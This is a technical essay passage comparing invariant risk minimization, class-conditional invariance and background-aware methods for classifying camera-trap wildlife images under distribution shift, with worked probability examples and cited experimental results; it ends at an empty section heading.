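Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on images with *Colored MNIST*, which they made from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. They flipped the label of a random 25% of the images, so a program that reads every digit correctly scores 75%. They then coloured each digit red or green according to its final label, but reversed the colour in 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

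Colour is therefore the better clue in training, with an average accuracy of 85% against 75% for shape. Even a program that uses both should follow the colour whenever they conflict. The table gives average accuracies over ten runs, except in the last two rows, whose values follow from how the images were made.

| Predictor | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
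| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Colour alone | 85% | 10% |
| Digit shape alone, read perfectly | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training fails as expected, although the network didn't rely on colour alone. No general rule based on colour and shape can beat 85% in training, so its score of 87.4% suggests that it memorised some of the flipped labels. IRM recovers most of the accuracy of a network trained on grey images. It still scores about four points lower in the test environment than in training, compared with half a point for the grey-image network, so it probably still relies on colour to some extent. Arjovsky and colleagues also found that IRM's predictions were not perfectly invariant, especially where the network was most confident, and they suspect that too few images fell in that range to detect small differences. When Choe and colleagues repeated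 the experiment, they got 66.2% for IRMv1 and 70.6% for grey images.

The result depends heavily on λ. A classifier that is 85% confident in colour has a much lower ordinary error than one that is 75% confident in shape, and its penalty is only 0.015. With cross-entropy as the error, the shape classifier beats the colour classifier only if λ is above about 19. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) uses a λ of 20 on a version with three training environments, while *DivIL* (2025) uses about 91,257, chosen by a random search over 50 settings. *DivIL* also warms up for 190 iterations before the penalty takes full effect. The starting point matters because a network that outputs zero for every image incurs no penalty, and a heavy penalty applied from the start may keep it there. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) suggests that starting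 with ordinary training can probably replace the more delicate schedules.

Choe and colleagues also changed how much each clue varied between environments. When colour disagreed with the label 20% of the time on average, IRMv1 did better the further apart the disagreement rates in the two training environments were, and it beat chance once they differed by five percentage points. The researchers then restored the original colour rates, which were ten points apart, and made the label noise also differ between environments, so that shape was no longer perfectly stable. Accuracy was still 70.4% when the noise differed by five points. It fell to about 50% at ten points, where shape and colour were equally unstable, and at larger differences the network relied increasingly on colour. So IRMv1 relies on whichever clue varies less, whether or not that clue belongs to the object.

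### From coloured digits to camera traps

Colored MNIST reproduces the main difficulty of camera traps. An irrelevant clue correlates with the label in every training environment, but the strength of the correlation varies and the clue fails in a new environment. The input is an image, so the network has to construct its own features. Although the colours were added, the handwriting is real. Choe and colleagues found a similar pattern in text, where they made punctuation marks correlate with positive and negative sentences. After they reversed the correlation, IRMv1 scored 61.4%, almost the same as a model trained on unaltered sentences, while ordinary training scored 30.4%.

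The largest difference between the coloured digits and camera-trap images is that nobody can tell from a single digit which environment it came from, because both environments contain red and green examples of every digit. In a camera-trap image, the background usually identifies the camera. This undermines the definition of invariance, which compares environments only where they share the same features.

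In the earlier example of two cameras, a fallen tree appears in every picture from one and in none from the other. If the representation records only whether the tree is present, the best classifier at both cameras is 99% confident of a deer when the tree is present and 99% confident of a raccoon when it isn't. The tree rule is therefore an invariant predictor. It incurs no penalty in IRMv1 and has a lower error than the animal rule, which is right 95% of the time, so IRM too would select the tree rule. Adding cameras lengthens the list of landmarks but doesn't rule out this kind of solution. Arjovsky and colleagues recognise that environments with no inputs in common are a challenge. They rely on the final classifier being simple, hoping that a simple pattern that holds at each site separately also holds beyond them, but the tree rule is about as simple as a classifier can be.

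The true clue is also unusually weak in the toy problem, because a quarter of the labels are wrong. Annotators of wildlife pictures make far fewer mistakes when the animal is clear, so the animal is often the better clue even in training. In the toy problem's test environment, the link between colour and label reverses, which is a harsher change than a fallen tree being absent at the next camera. The two classes are also equally common in every environment of the toy problem, and the digits look the same, whereas the mix of species changes from camera to camera.

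### Why IRM doesn't simply match the features

An older approach to the same problem, from the field of *domain adaptation*, trains a network on labelled images from one environment so that it will work in another where the images have no labels. It usually looks for features that have the same distribution in both environments. The reasoning is that if the features don't reveal which camera took a picture, the classifier can't be using the scenery. This would at least exclude the fallen tree. The approach makes P(Φ(X)) the same across environments, while IRM makes P(Y | Φ(X)) the same.

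Arjovsky and colleagues reject matching feature distributions across environments because a cause's distribution can differ between them. In the three-variable example, X₁ has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so a method that requires the distributions to match would have to distort or discard the variable that gives the stable prediction.

Their other objection is that the mix of classes can differ between environments. Suppose half the pictures at one camera show deer, and nine in ten at another. A classifier that recognised the animals would do well at both. But if the features must have the same distribution at both cameras, the classifier must label the same share of pictures "deer" at both. Whatever that share is, its error rates at the two cameras add up to at least 40 percentage points. A classifier that is perfect at the first camera labels half the pictures "deer",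 so it can be right on at most 60% of the pictures at the second. (Arjovsky and colleagues put the limit at 20%, which doesn't follow from their own numbers.)

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a general lower limit of this kind on the combined error. The limit rises as the difference between the label mixes grows, and falls as the remaining difference between the features grows. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that match features while minimising error in the first environment "fundamentally flawed when label distributions differ".

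One repair is to match the features separately within each class, so that deer have the same distribution of features at both cameras, and so do raccoons. This approach, class-conditional invariance, keeps P(Φ(X) | Y) the same across environments. Arjovsky and colleagues concede that it could in principle solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does, because neither the digits nor the share of each class differs between environments. But they object that it fails when the makeup of a class changes. If the deer at one camera are mostly adults and at another mostly spotted fawns, a feature that detects spots is distributed differently among the deer at the two cameras. The method would suppress that feature, even though a spotted coat indicates a deer at both.

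But IRM has trouble with a case that class-conditional matching handles well. The indistinct brown flank from the earlier example is equally common among deer at every camera, and likewise for raccoons, but the probability that it belongs to a deer changes with the mix of species. IRM would therefore penalise a network for relying on the flank, although it is part of the animal. Arjovsky and colleagues, like Cloudera Fast Forward Labs, use the annotation as the target and treat it as an effect of the picture.

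## The view that recognition runs from effect to cause

A rival account starts with the animal instead of the annotator and holds that the species causes the picture. A raccoon walks past, the sensor records a pattern of pixels, and the classifier works backwards from the pixels to the raccoon. On this account, how raccoons look in photographs should stay the same from camera to camera. This is different from the probability that a photograph with a given look shows a raccoon.

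### Predicting a cause from its effect

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) calls a prediction *causal* if it goes from cause to effect and *anticausal* if it goes from effect to cause. Its example of anticausal prediction is reading a handwritten digit. A person's intention to write a 7 causes the hand movements that produce the image, so the label Y causes the image X.

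Their main assumption is that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect is independent of how often each cause occurs. If one of the two changes, there is no reason to expect the other to change with it. In causal prediction the mechanism is P(Y | X), the very thing a classifier estimates, so it should survive a change in the inputs. In anticausal prediction the mechanism is P(X | Y), and the classifier has to estimate something that also depends on how common each label is:

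P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y) / P(X).

If people start writing more 7s, a scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7 becomes more likely to be a 7, although nobody's handwriting has changed.

Schölkopf and colleagues offer this as a way of thinking and prove no theorems. They also consider only a cause and an effect with no hidden common cause, whereas at a camera trap the location influences both the species and the scenery. The distribution of whole pictures of raccoons therefore changes between cameras, and only the part of the picture that the animal produces could keep the same distribution.

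This reversal is a difficulty for the argument from invariance to causation. The direct causes of a raccoon's presence are things like food, water and nightfall, not pixels. A predictor that may use only causes of the raccoon's presence therefore has no inputs and must give every picture the same answer. *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022) calls the naive causally invariant predictor "vacuous" in problems of this kind. The problem gets worse if the variables are the things photographed instead of the pixels. A pond that attracts raccoons is a cause of their presence and a ringed tail is an effect, so a search for causes would keep the pond and discard the tail.

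Location adds a second problem because it affects which species appear. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) requires that environments not act directly on the target. For invariant risk minimization (IRM), Arjovsky and colleagues relax this by letting the noise in the target vary, but the average value of the target given its direct causes must be the same in every environment. If the target is the species, a camera where raccoons are common and another where coyotes are common violate that condition, unless the variables include whatever makes the species differ between the two places.

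### A tail marking at two cameras

Cloudera Fast Forward Labs support their premise that animals change little by saying that a raccoon looks like a raccoon "in the mountains and in your backyard". This claim is about appearance given the species, P(Φ(X) | Y), so it supports class-conditional invariance. IRM instead requires predictive invariance, which concerns P(Y | Φ(X)).

Suppose a tail marking is visible in 90% of raccoon images and 10% of coyote images at every camera. Raccoons make up 32% of the images at one camera and 72% at another, roughly as they do at Cloudera's training and test cameras.

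| Per 100 images | Raccoons 32% | Raccoons 72% |
|---|---|---|
| Raccoons with the marking | 28.8 | 64.8 |
| Coyotes with the marking | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Probability of raccoon, marking visible | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Probability of raccoon, marking not visible | 0.05 | 0.22 |

The marking multiplies the odds of a raccoon by nine at both cameras, but the prior odds differ between the cameras. The marking is therefore not predictively invariant, even though it is class-conditionally invariant by construction.

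But the rule "marking means raccoon, no marking means coyote" is right on 90% of the images at both cameras, and would be at any other camera, whatever the mix of species. As long as each species makes up at least a tenth of the images, no other rule based on the marking does better. The marking is therefore a dependable clue, and it fails IRM's definition only because the appropriate confidence in the rule's answers varies between cameras.

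IRMv1, the version people train in practice, could keep the marking, but only because its penalty is less strict than the definition. A classifier that follows the rule might be 90% confident in every answer. At the first camera, it would be overconfident when the marking is visible (the right figure is 81%) and underconfident when it isn't (95%). These errors cancel exactly in the penalty, as they do at the second camera, so the penalty is zero.

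The two kinds of invariance agree if the species can be known with certainty from both the presence and the absence of the marking. If every raccoon image shows the marking and no coyote image does, the probability of a raccoon is 1 with the marking and 0 without it at every camera. If the marking is visible in only 90% of raccoon images and no coyote images, an animal with a visible marking is still certain to be a raccoon at every camera, but without a visible marking the probability of a raccoon is 4% at one camera and 20% at the other.

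Class-conditional and predictive invariance also agree for this marking if the species mix is the same at every camera, even if it isn't half and half, because Bayes' rule then combines the same numbers each time. For features with more than two values, class-conditional invariance still guarantees predictive invariance when the mix is constant but, as Arjovsky and colleagues note, is the stricter requirement.

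Schölkopf and colleagues suggest a remedy that still uses the marking. In *label shift*, which they call prior probability shift, the frequency of each label changes. One can learn P(X | Y) once and then apply Bayes' rule with the new frequencies. At a third camera where half the images show raccoons, an image with the marking has a 0.9 probability of showing a raccoon.

The new frequencies can be estimated from unlabelled pictures. If 67.6% of the images at a new camera show the marking, the raccoon share r has to satisfy 0.9r + 0.1(1 − r) = 0.676, which gives r = 0.72. This works whenever the marking is more common in one species than in the other, provided that only the mix of species has changed. Suppose instead that the new camera sits so close to the path that half the tails are out of frame, and the marking is visible in 45% of raccoon images and 5% of coyote images. If raccoons still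 make up 72% of the images, only 33.8% of all images show the marking, and the same equation wrongly gives a raccoon share of about 30%. The method therefore requires first working out whether the mix or the mechanism changed. Schölkopf and colleagues give only rough ideas for doing this, which need further assumptions about the noise.

### The reply from annotation

Arjovsky and colleagues answer the anticausal account in an invented dialogue between two graduate students, Eric and Irma, at the end of their paper. Irma recalls a lecture in which Schölkopf said that P(Y | X) often varies between environments when X is an effect of Y. Eric thinks that most supervised learning, including image classification, is causal, because the network predicts labels that people assigned after looking at the pixels. Projects often have several people label each image so that the label is close to a fixed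 function of the picture. If annotators everywhere apply the same function, P(label | pixels) stays the same even when the species mix changes.

 

The reply doesn't cover labels that come from somewhere other than the picture. Irma's own exception is an X-ray labelled with a biopsy result. Beery and colleagues report that biologists also often label a hard camera-trap frame using an easier one from the same burst. In Snapshot Serengeti, a large collection from the African savanna, a single species label sometimes covers up to ten frames, although the animal was present in only a few of them. Some of the labelled pictures that Cloudera Fast Forward Labs looked through showed only a patch of fur against the lens.

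A raccoon and a coyote may be equally likely to produce the same grey blur. An annotator who sees only that frame will write "unknown" at both cameras. A biologist who checks the next frame will write the correct species, and because the species mix differs between the cameras, she will label the blur "raccoon" 32% of the time at one and 72% at the other. In her case the animal causes both the blur and the label, the blur doesn't cause the label, and P(label | pixels) changes with the species mix.

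How much this matters depends on how many frames are like the blurred one. In the 2018 test, the network's error at unseen cameras fell by nearly a third when one correct frame per burst was enough, so many of the frames it got wrong had easier neighbours. But a biologist may have had no trouble with the frames it got wrong.

Sharp pictures don't make the tail marking invariant either. An annotator who goes by face, build and tail together can label perfectly consistently at both cameras, and the probability of "raccoon" given the marking alone will still be 0.81 at one and 0.96 at the other. The annotation reply is about the whole picture, so it applies only to a representation that captures enough of the picture to determine the label.

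The whole picture is one such representation. Arjovsky and colleagues make this point about a simple model with noisy labels, in which leaving the input untouched already gives an invariant predictor. But ordinary training is already meant to estimate P(label | whole picture). Irma herself says that if annotations make the problem causal, ordinary training has "great chances of succeeding", so the better the reply works, the less IRM can improve on ordinary training.

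The students still see a use for invariance where the environments have no pictures in common, or where there is too little data for the size of the network. The first case does arise in practice, since cameras at different sites share practically no pictures. But invariance is then a remedy for what a network fails to learn from limited data, and the label's causal direction is no longer much of the reason for using it. Schölkopf and colleagues give a similar warning about causal prediction. Even when P(Y | X) is stable, training on finite data may favour a simple function that fits well where the training inputs were common and badly elsewhere.

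The coloured digits can't be used to decide between the two accounts, because they were constructed so that shape causes the label, as in the annotation account, and the label causes colour. In ordinary handwriting, shape would also be an effect of the label on Schölkopf's account.

### What unlabelled data can reveal about direction

The direction of causation has a testable consequence for *semi-supervised learning*, which adds unlabelled inputs to the labelled training data. If X causes Y and the mechanism is independent of the inputs, learning more about P(X) provides no information about P(Y | X), so the extra inputs shouldn't help. They may help if Y causes X.

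Schölkopf and colleagues checked this against three published comparisons, sorting the datasets by whether the inputs were mainly causes of the target or included its effects. In one comparison, of 26 datasets, a classifier that trained on its own guesses for the unlabelled examples made no significant gain on the three causal datasets but gained on several others. In another, of regression methods, unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156) and usually made little difference on the nine causal ones (p = 0.65). The evidence supports the view but is limited. The sorting was subjective, and 0.0156 is the lowest p-value the test can give for seven datasets.

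Taken literally, the annotation reply implies that unlabelled wildlife pictures are useless for training a species classifier, which would be surprising. Annotators learned the word "raccoon" from raccoons, so how they label pictures is not independent of what raccoons look like. Pixels may therefore cause the annotation without the labelling process having the independence that the theory assumes.

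### Looking for causal direction in photographs

Before co-writing the IRM paper, Lopez-Paz and Bottou worked with Schölkopf on *Discovering Causal Signals in Images* (Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues, 2016), which treats the parts of an object as its effects. The paper defines causation between things in a scene by what would happen if one of them were removed. Without a bridge, the car on it couldn't be there, but without the car, the bridge would remain, so the bridge causes the car's presence. The paper calls a feature *causal* if it causes the object to be there, like asphalt for a car, and *anticausal* if the object's presence brings it about, like a car's wheels.

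They expected features of the object itself to be mostly anticausal. They expected features of the surroundings to show little or no pattern, since asphalt is a cause of the car but the car's shadow is an effect. To test this, they needed a way to judge causal direction from photographs, without intervening on anything.

They trained a small network on artificial scatterplots for which they knew which variable was the cause. Such plots can contain evidence of the causal direction. For example, if an effect equals a function of its cause plus independent noise, then predicting the cause from the effect usually leaves errors whose spread depends on the effect. The network classified the direction correctly for 79% of a standard collection of one hundred real cause-and-effect pairs.

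They then took 99,309 photographs containing objects from 20 categories, such as "dog", "bus" and "chair". One image network computed 512 features for each photograph, and another scored how strongly the photograph suggested each category. For every feature and category pair, they plotted the two sets of numbers against each other and ran the direction network on the plot. For each category, they kept the 1% of features that looked most causal and the 1% that looked most anticausal, or about five of each. Finally, they blacked out either the object or its surroundings and measured how much each feature changed.

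The top 1% of anticausal features depended more on the object than the top 1% of causal features did in all 20 categories. With the top 20%, this held in 16 categories. Features of the surroundings showed no consistent pattern, and the result for objects did not appear when ordinary correlation replaced the direction network.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues put the odds of getting 20 out of 20 by chance at about one in a million. That estimate treats the categories as 20 independent coin tosses, though they share the same 512 features and many of the same photographs. The direction network's inputs were also scores that two other networks had computed from the same pixels, and nobody had controlled how the photographs were selected. Among the strongest links it found between whole objects were "bus causes car" and "television causes chair", which are less plausible than a link from a car to its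 wheels. The study is still some evidence that an object's parts behave statistically like its effects, as the anticausal account predicts.

### Which invariance suits which causal graph

If the right kind of invariance depends on the direction of causation, one should draw the causal graph before choosing a training method. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) approaches this through stress tests, in which someone changes a detail of the input that shouldn't matter and sees whether the prediction changes. Let X(z) be the photograph as it would have been with scenery z. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to scenery if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for any two sceneries z and z′, so the same raccoon in the same pose gets the same prediction in front of any bush.

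Nobody has photographs of the same moment in front of two different bushes, so the paper derives conditions that a counterfactually invariant predictor must meet in data that people can collect. Training can enforce those conditions, but doing so only partly ensures the invariance.

For camera traps, the reasoning depends on whether the label is the species itself or an annotation. If the species causes the animal's appearance, and the location affects only the scenery and the species mix, then a predictor that ignores scenery responds to the animal alone. Its outputs must therefore have the same distribution among raccoons at every camera, a condition called class-conditional invariance. If the label is an annotation, the makeup of a class can differ between cameras, as with the adult deer and spotted fawns in the earlier example, and enforcing this condition would penalise a good predictor.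 *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* warns that methods designed for one causal structure need not perform well under another.

A predictor can meet the condition and still rely on the scenery. If raccoons appear only at night at every camera, a darkness detector gives the same output for every raccoon. Switching from predictive to class-conditional invariance corrects the treatment of the tail marking but doesn't solve this problem.

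*Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* develops a method for the case where Y causes X. It assumes that the structural causal relationships stay fixed across environments while certain non-causal ones vary. Its first goal is a predictor that works unchanged in every environment. Its second is a *transportable* representation, from which a few examples are enough to learn a predictor for a new environment, since even a good invariant predictor may be far from the best one there. Both are useful in the tail-marking example, because the fixed rule is right 90% of the time anywhere, and a small sample from a new camera would supply the species mix needed to set the confidence correctly.

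Another approach is to create the missing pairs of pictures by *data augmentation*, which makes altered copies of a training image, for instance by cropping or recolouring it. A network can then learn without labels by giving copies of the same image similar representations. The content is whatever the alterations preserve, and the style is whatever they change. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) states its theoretical claim in its title. Since both copies show the same animal, a difference in species mix between cameras can't make a raccoon's tail look unstable. But the person who chooses the alterations also decides what counts as content. A fallen tree that remains in every copy of a deer picture is content, but pasting the deer onto other backgrounds would make the tree style. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly say that augmentation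 enforces invariances people already know about, while IRM is meant to discover unknown ones.

The two invariances are still easy to confuse. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (Cheng and Li, 2026) lists IRM among the methods that look for invariant representations, then gives class-conditional invariance as the commonly adopted criterion. The paper's own causal model doesn't exactly fit either side of the dispute, because hidden factors produce both the label and the picture, much as the animal produced both the blur and the biologist's label.

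They object that a feature can be stable but useless. A date stamp in the corner of every photograph would pass a class-conditional test but carry no information about the species. They propose dividing the representation into segments and intervening on them. Replacing one segment with the corresponding segment from other images shows whether correct predictions depend on it, and keeping that segment while replacing all the others shows whether it is sufficient. This requires each segment to represent the same thing at every camera. The method would expose the date stamp as useless, but a classifier that had learned the fallen tree would also lose its correct answers if the tree's segment were replaced. The swap shows what the classifier relies on, but not whether that feature belongs to the deer.

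## The view that the background is evidence worth using

Someone who only wants correct labels for images from a new camera may not care whether a feature belongs to the animal or to the background. A blurred, spotted flank could be a leopard's or a jaguar's, so a classifier that ignores the background has to guess. If the picture also shows dry African savanna, the animal is almost certainly a leopard, because jaguars live wild only in the Americas.

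Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, apply this reasoning to iWildCam, a collection of camera-trap photographs that includes Kenyan savanna and Guatemalan forest. They point out that wild African elephants are very unlikely to turn up in Guatemala. The animals in these photographs are also often blurred or hidden, so a classifier may need the habitat to identify them. A method that discards everything that varies between cameras would then lose accuracy.

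But the fallen tree is also background, and it's useless at every other camera. The case for using the background depends on telling scenery that helps at other cameras from scenery that doesn't.

### Habitat and the accidents of one site

Gao and colleagues sort image features by whether they differ between cameras and whether they help predict the species across all the cameras where someone might use the classifier.

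| Feature | Differs between cameras? | Predicts the species across all cameras? |
|---|---|---|
| The animal's body shape | No | Yes |
| Which way the animal faces | No | No |
| Savanna or forest | Yes | Yes |
| Two trees in view or three | Yes | No |

Gao and colleagues would keep habitat as well as body shape, whereas the invariance argument supports keeping only body shape. Habitat fails the test of predictive invariance if the probability of an elephant in savanna varies from camera to camera, but it can still raise average accuracy at new cameras. It will mislead the classifier at some of them, such as a savanna camera that no elephant ever passes. Someone who needs a guarantee for the worst camera therefore has more reason to discard habitat than someone who cares about the average.

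Classifiers learn incidental details of the background because, when there are few cameras, each habitat appears with the same landmarks. If the only forest camera has a fallen tree in view, "forest" and "fallen tree" predict the same species equally well in the training data. More pictures from that camera wouldn't separate the two, but pictures from other forest cameras would.

Gao and colleagues work this out for a linear model in which the target depends partly on the object and partly on the habitat. Ignoring every feature that differs between cameras adds an error K, which stays the same however many cameras the training data cover. Ordinary training on D cameras has an expected extra error of at least K(1 − D/p), where p is the number of features that differ between cameras and D is smaller than p. Their simulations use 5 habitat features and 500 accidental ones, so by this formula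 ordinary training on 101 cameras would still have an expected extra error of at least 0.8K. Scrambling the accidental features in the training data while leaving the habitat features intact makes the extra error shrink roughly in proportion to (log D)/D.

These results assume unlimited pictures from each camera. In a simulation with a total of 5,000 examples, discarding everything that differed between cameras worked better than ordinary training when there were few cameras and worse when there were many. The theory also assumes that new cameras come from the same population as the training cameras. This may not hold when a classifier that has learned which animals live in Kenyan savanna is used in a savanna on another continent.

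### Pasting animals onto other backgrounds

To test the idea on photographs, Gao and colleagues cut out animals and pasted them onto backgrounds from the 243 training cameras. One version used any background, while the other used only backgrounds from cameras that had also photographed the animal's species, which roughly preserves the habitat while changing the trees and rocks. They ran a similar experiment on bird calls recorded by nine training microphones, mixing each call into recordings from any region or only from the same region.

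The scores below are macro F1. A species' F1 score combines how many of its pictures the classifier finds with how often the classifier is right when it names that species. Macro F1 averages these scores over all species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

| Training data | Wildlife, seen cameras | Wildlife, unseen cameras | Birds, seen microphones | Birds, unseen microphones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
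| Original only | 46.5 | 30.2 | 70.0 | 27.8 |
| With pasting onto any background | 47.1 | 34.7 | 76.0 | 33.7 |
| With pasting that respects species or region | 50.2 | 36.5 | 75.6 | 37.8 |

At unseen cameras, unrestricted pasting improved performance by 4.5 points, and the restriction added another 1.8. Most of the improvement therefore came from removing the correlation between species and place, as the invariance side would expect. The remaining 1.8 points are evidence for keeping the habitat, as are the 4.1 points that the regional restriction added for birds.

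Besides habitat, though, the restriction preserves which species appear together at a camera. It also avoids implausible pictures, such as an elephant in a Guatemalan forest, that might be poor training examples for other reasons. It supplies no new location for a species that only one camera has photographed. The benefit was also smaller with a stronger starting model, CLIP, a large network already trained on pictures and text. Restricted pasting raised its score at unseen cameras from 43.5 to 45.5.

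The Serengeti experiment by Mesnage and colleagues used unrestricted pasting, and its average gain at held-back locations favours breaking the link with the background. However, the program did worse on eight species. Two of them, the hippopotamus and the waterbuck, stay close to water, so pasting them onto dry plains may have removed a useful clue. That explanation is less convincing for the elephant and the bat-eared fox, which are also among the eight, and the program generally did worse on species with few usable cut-outs. All the cameras were in one national park, so the experiment can't show how pasting would affect a move between very different habitats.

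In the 2018 test, cropping pictures to the animal lowered the error at unseen cameras, even though it discarded most of the habitat. Any useful information lost with the habitat mattered less there than the closer view of the animal.

### When all the features beat the causal ones

The largest test of whether causal features transfer better uses tabular data instead of photographs. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied 16 prediction tasks, such as predicting whether someone is unemployed, has diabetes or will vote. The data for each task came from several environments, so they could train models in some and test them in another.

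They counted a feature as causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. A broader "arguably causal" set added features that plausibly affect the target, including those the target may affect in return. For diabetes, 4 of the 25 features were causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The broader set had 17, including obesity, which can lead to diabetes but can also result from insulin treatment. Another six, such as high blood pressure, were probable effects of the disease.

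In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the highest accuracy, up to statistical error, both in the training environments and in the new one. In seven tasks, models limited to the causal features often did little more than predict the most common answer. The causal models weren't more stable either. Accuracy dropped significantly less in the new environment with all the features in seven tasks. It dropped less with the causal features alone in one task, hospital mortality, and only because that model predicted the most common answer. These counts don't measure how large the advantage was.

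Adding probable effects of the target to the causal features also improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks that had such features. That's surprising, because in two of the five, a model that used only the effects did extremely badly in the new environment. In the eight tasks with enough environments to run them, neither invariant risk minimization (IRM) nor any of four other causally motivated methods improved on an ordinary model that used the arguably causal features.

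There was one exception in the robustness checks. When the task was to predict whether a pupil would answer a question correctly, removing the skill that the question tested improved accuracy in the new environment. This does not support the case for relying on causal features, because the skill clearly affects whether the pupil answers correctly.

A defender of causal features can object that the causal sets were too small. For hospital mortality, Nastl and Hardt classified only five of 7,491 features as causal, and almost any five features would probably predict less accurately than all 7,491. The theory guarantees stability only for a complete set of causes, and they acknowledge that their strict rule may have left some out. Their results for broader sets, which included more possible causes, partly answer the objection. In 15 of the 16 tasks, the drop in accuracy with these sets was indistinguishable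 from the drop with all the features, so adding possible causes did not make a model more stable than using every feature.

The shifts were also natural, such as a change from one group of people to another, and nobody was trying to break the models. Causal prediction has the lowest worst-case error when the features may change in any way and by any amount. Nastl and Hardt accept this, and in their own simulations causal features predicted better only after a strong shift, as the cause X₁ did in the earlier three-variable example.

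Finally, tables differ from images. A column for age means the same thing everywhere, whereas an image network has to construct its own features, which may include a detector for one fallen tree. Nastl and Hardt suggest that using all available features works in tables because the environments may contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions. If each kind of case also has the same best answer everywhere, the best rule in one environment is the best in all of them. Camera traps don't fit this explanation, since the view from one camera never appears at another. I therefore take the study as strong evidence against assuming that known causes predict more reliably in new environments when the data are ordinary tables, but as weak evidence about landmarks in photographs.

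### Deciding when to trust a proxy

Missing causes weaken a causal model and can make non-causal features valuable. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise, but C₁ is unrecorded. A third variable, X = C₁ − C₂ + noise, has no effect on Y but carries information about C₁. In photographs, lush plants could be such a variable if they indicate water outside the frame.

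Let C₁, C₂ and both noises be independent with variance 1. Predicting Y from C₂ alone gives a mean squared error of 2. Using X as well lowers the error to 1.5, because X + C₂ is a noisy measurement of C₁.

Whether X still helps in a new environment depends on what has changed. If C₁ rises by 2 on average, the same predictors have an error of 6 without X and 2.5 with it. If X instead becomes noisier, by an added variance v, the error with X is 1.5 + v/4. X then does harm once v is above 2, so no fixed choice of features is best in both cases.

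Zuo and Wang therefore choose the features separately for each environment:

1. Fit one predictor for each candidate set of features, using the pooled training data.
2. Summarise the inputs in each training environment, for instance by their averages, spreads and correlations, and record how well each predictor does there.
3. Train a selector that uses the summary to pick the predictor with the lowest error, or to average several.
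4. In a new environment, compute the summary from unlabelled data and let the selector choose.

They tried this on hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., with four weather variables as features and each of 730 days as an environment. Their method had a mean squared error of 33.78, compared with 35.08 for ordinary least squares on all four variables. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) found no causes, so it predicted the average and had an error of 47.44. On census data, with US states as environments and income as the target, their method's error was 0.6140 against 0.6165 for least squares, a difference much smaller than the variation between groups of states. Both results favour using non-causal features, but adapting the choice of features reduced the error by only about 4% on the bicycle data and almost not at all on the census data.

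A more flexible competing method, which adjusts every coefficient to the new environment, did better on the bicycle data, at 30.37. But it can fail badly. With a fixed summary of the census inputs, its error for Alaska was 24.11, because Alaska's summary was far outside the range of the training states. The error there was 0.78 for least squares and 0.89 for Zuo and Wang's method.

Unlabelled inputs don't always show whether to use X. Extra variation in C₁ makes X more informative about Y, and extra noise in X makes it less informative, but the recorded inputs look the same in both cases. The selector also can't learn when to drop X unless X was unreliable in some training environments.

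### Learning what the background means at a new camera

Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, avoid that ambiguity by assuming that at least one feature has the same relationship to the label in every environment. They use that feature to work out how the unstable features relate to the label in the new environment.

Take the earlier tail marking, but suppose that raccoons and coyotes are equally common at every camera, so that a picture with the marking shows a raccoon 90% of the time and a picture without it 10%. At a new camera, 95% of the raccoon pictures and 5% of the coyote pictures come from the night, but the pictures have no labels, so nobody knows this. The method then works as follows:

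1. Give each picture a provisional label based on the marking: "raccoon" with probability 0.9 if the marking is visible and 0.1 if it isn't.
2. Estimate how often these labels are right. For a raccoon, the probability is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and it's the same for a coyote.
3. Learn to predict the provisional labels from the background. Here 78.8% of night pictures have the label "raccoon".
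4. Correct for the mistakes in the labels. The probability that a night picture shows a raccoon is (0.788 + 0.82 − 1) / (0.82 + 0.82 − 1) = 0.95.
5. Combine the two clues by multiplying their odds and dividing by the overall odds of a raccoon, which are 1 here. A night picture without the marking has odds of 19 × 1/9, or about 2.1, so it probably shows a raccoon.

The combined classifier is right 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the marking alone. At a camera where coyotes were the nocturnal animals, the same steps would produce a classifier that treats darkness as evidence of a coyote. Eastwood and colleagues prove that, with enough unlabelled data, the method reaches the best possible classifier for the two clues. This holds even if the stable feature is barely better than chance, although the method then needs more data.

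The proof assumes that the marking and the background are independent among animals of the same species at the same camera. Darkness that hides tails would violate this assumption. The proof also assumes that the marking is predictively invariant, and a change in the species mix violates that, as the earlier tail-marking example showed. At real cameras, someone would have to correct for the mix before the proof could apply.

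In a test on artificial data, the stable clue was right 75% of the time in every environment. The unstable clue was right 95% and 70% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. Ordinary training scored 9.9% in the test environment and IRM scored 74.9%. The new method scored 89.2%, close to the maximum of 90%, because it reversed the unstable clue, which was wrong 90% of the time there.

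The gains were smaller on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Adapting to the unlabelled test pictures raised accuracy by 2.1 to 2.9 percentage points, depending on the style. On a set of tumour slides, all the methods performed about equally well after proper tuning. These results support using unstable features, but the method needs a stable predictor to start from. Eastwood and colleagues say that obtaining one is perhaps the greatest challenge in practice.

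### A month of pictures from the same camera

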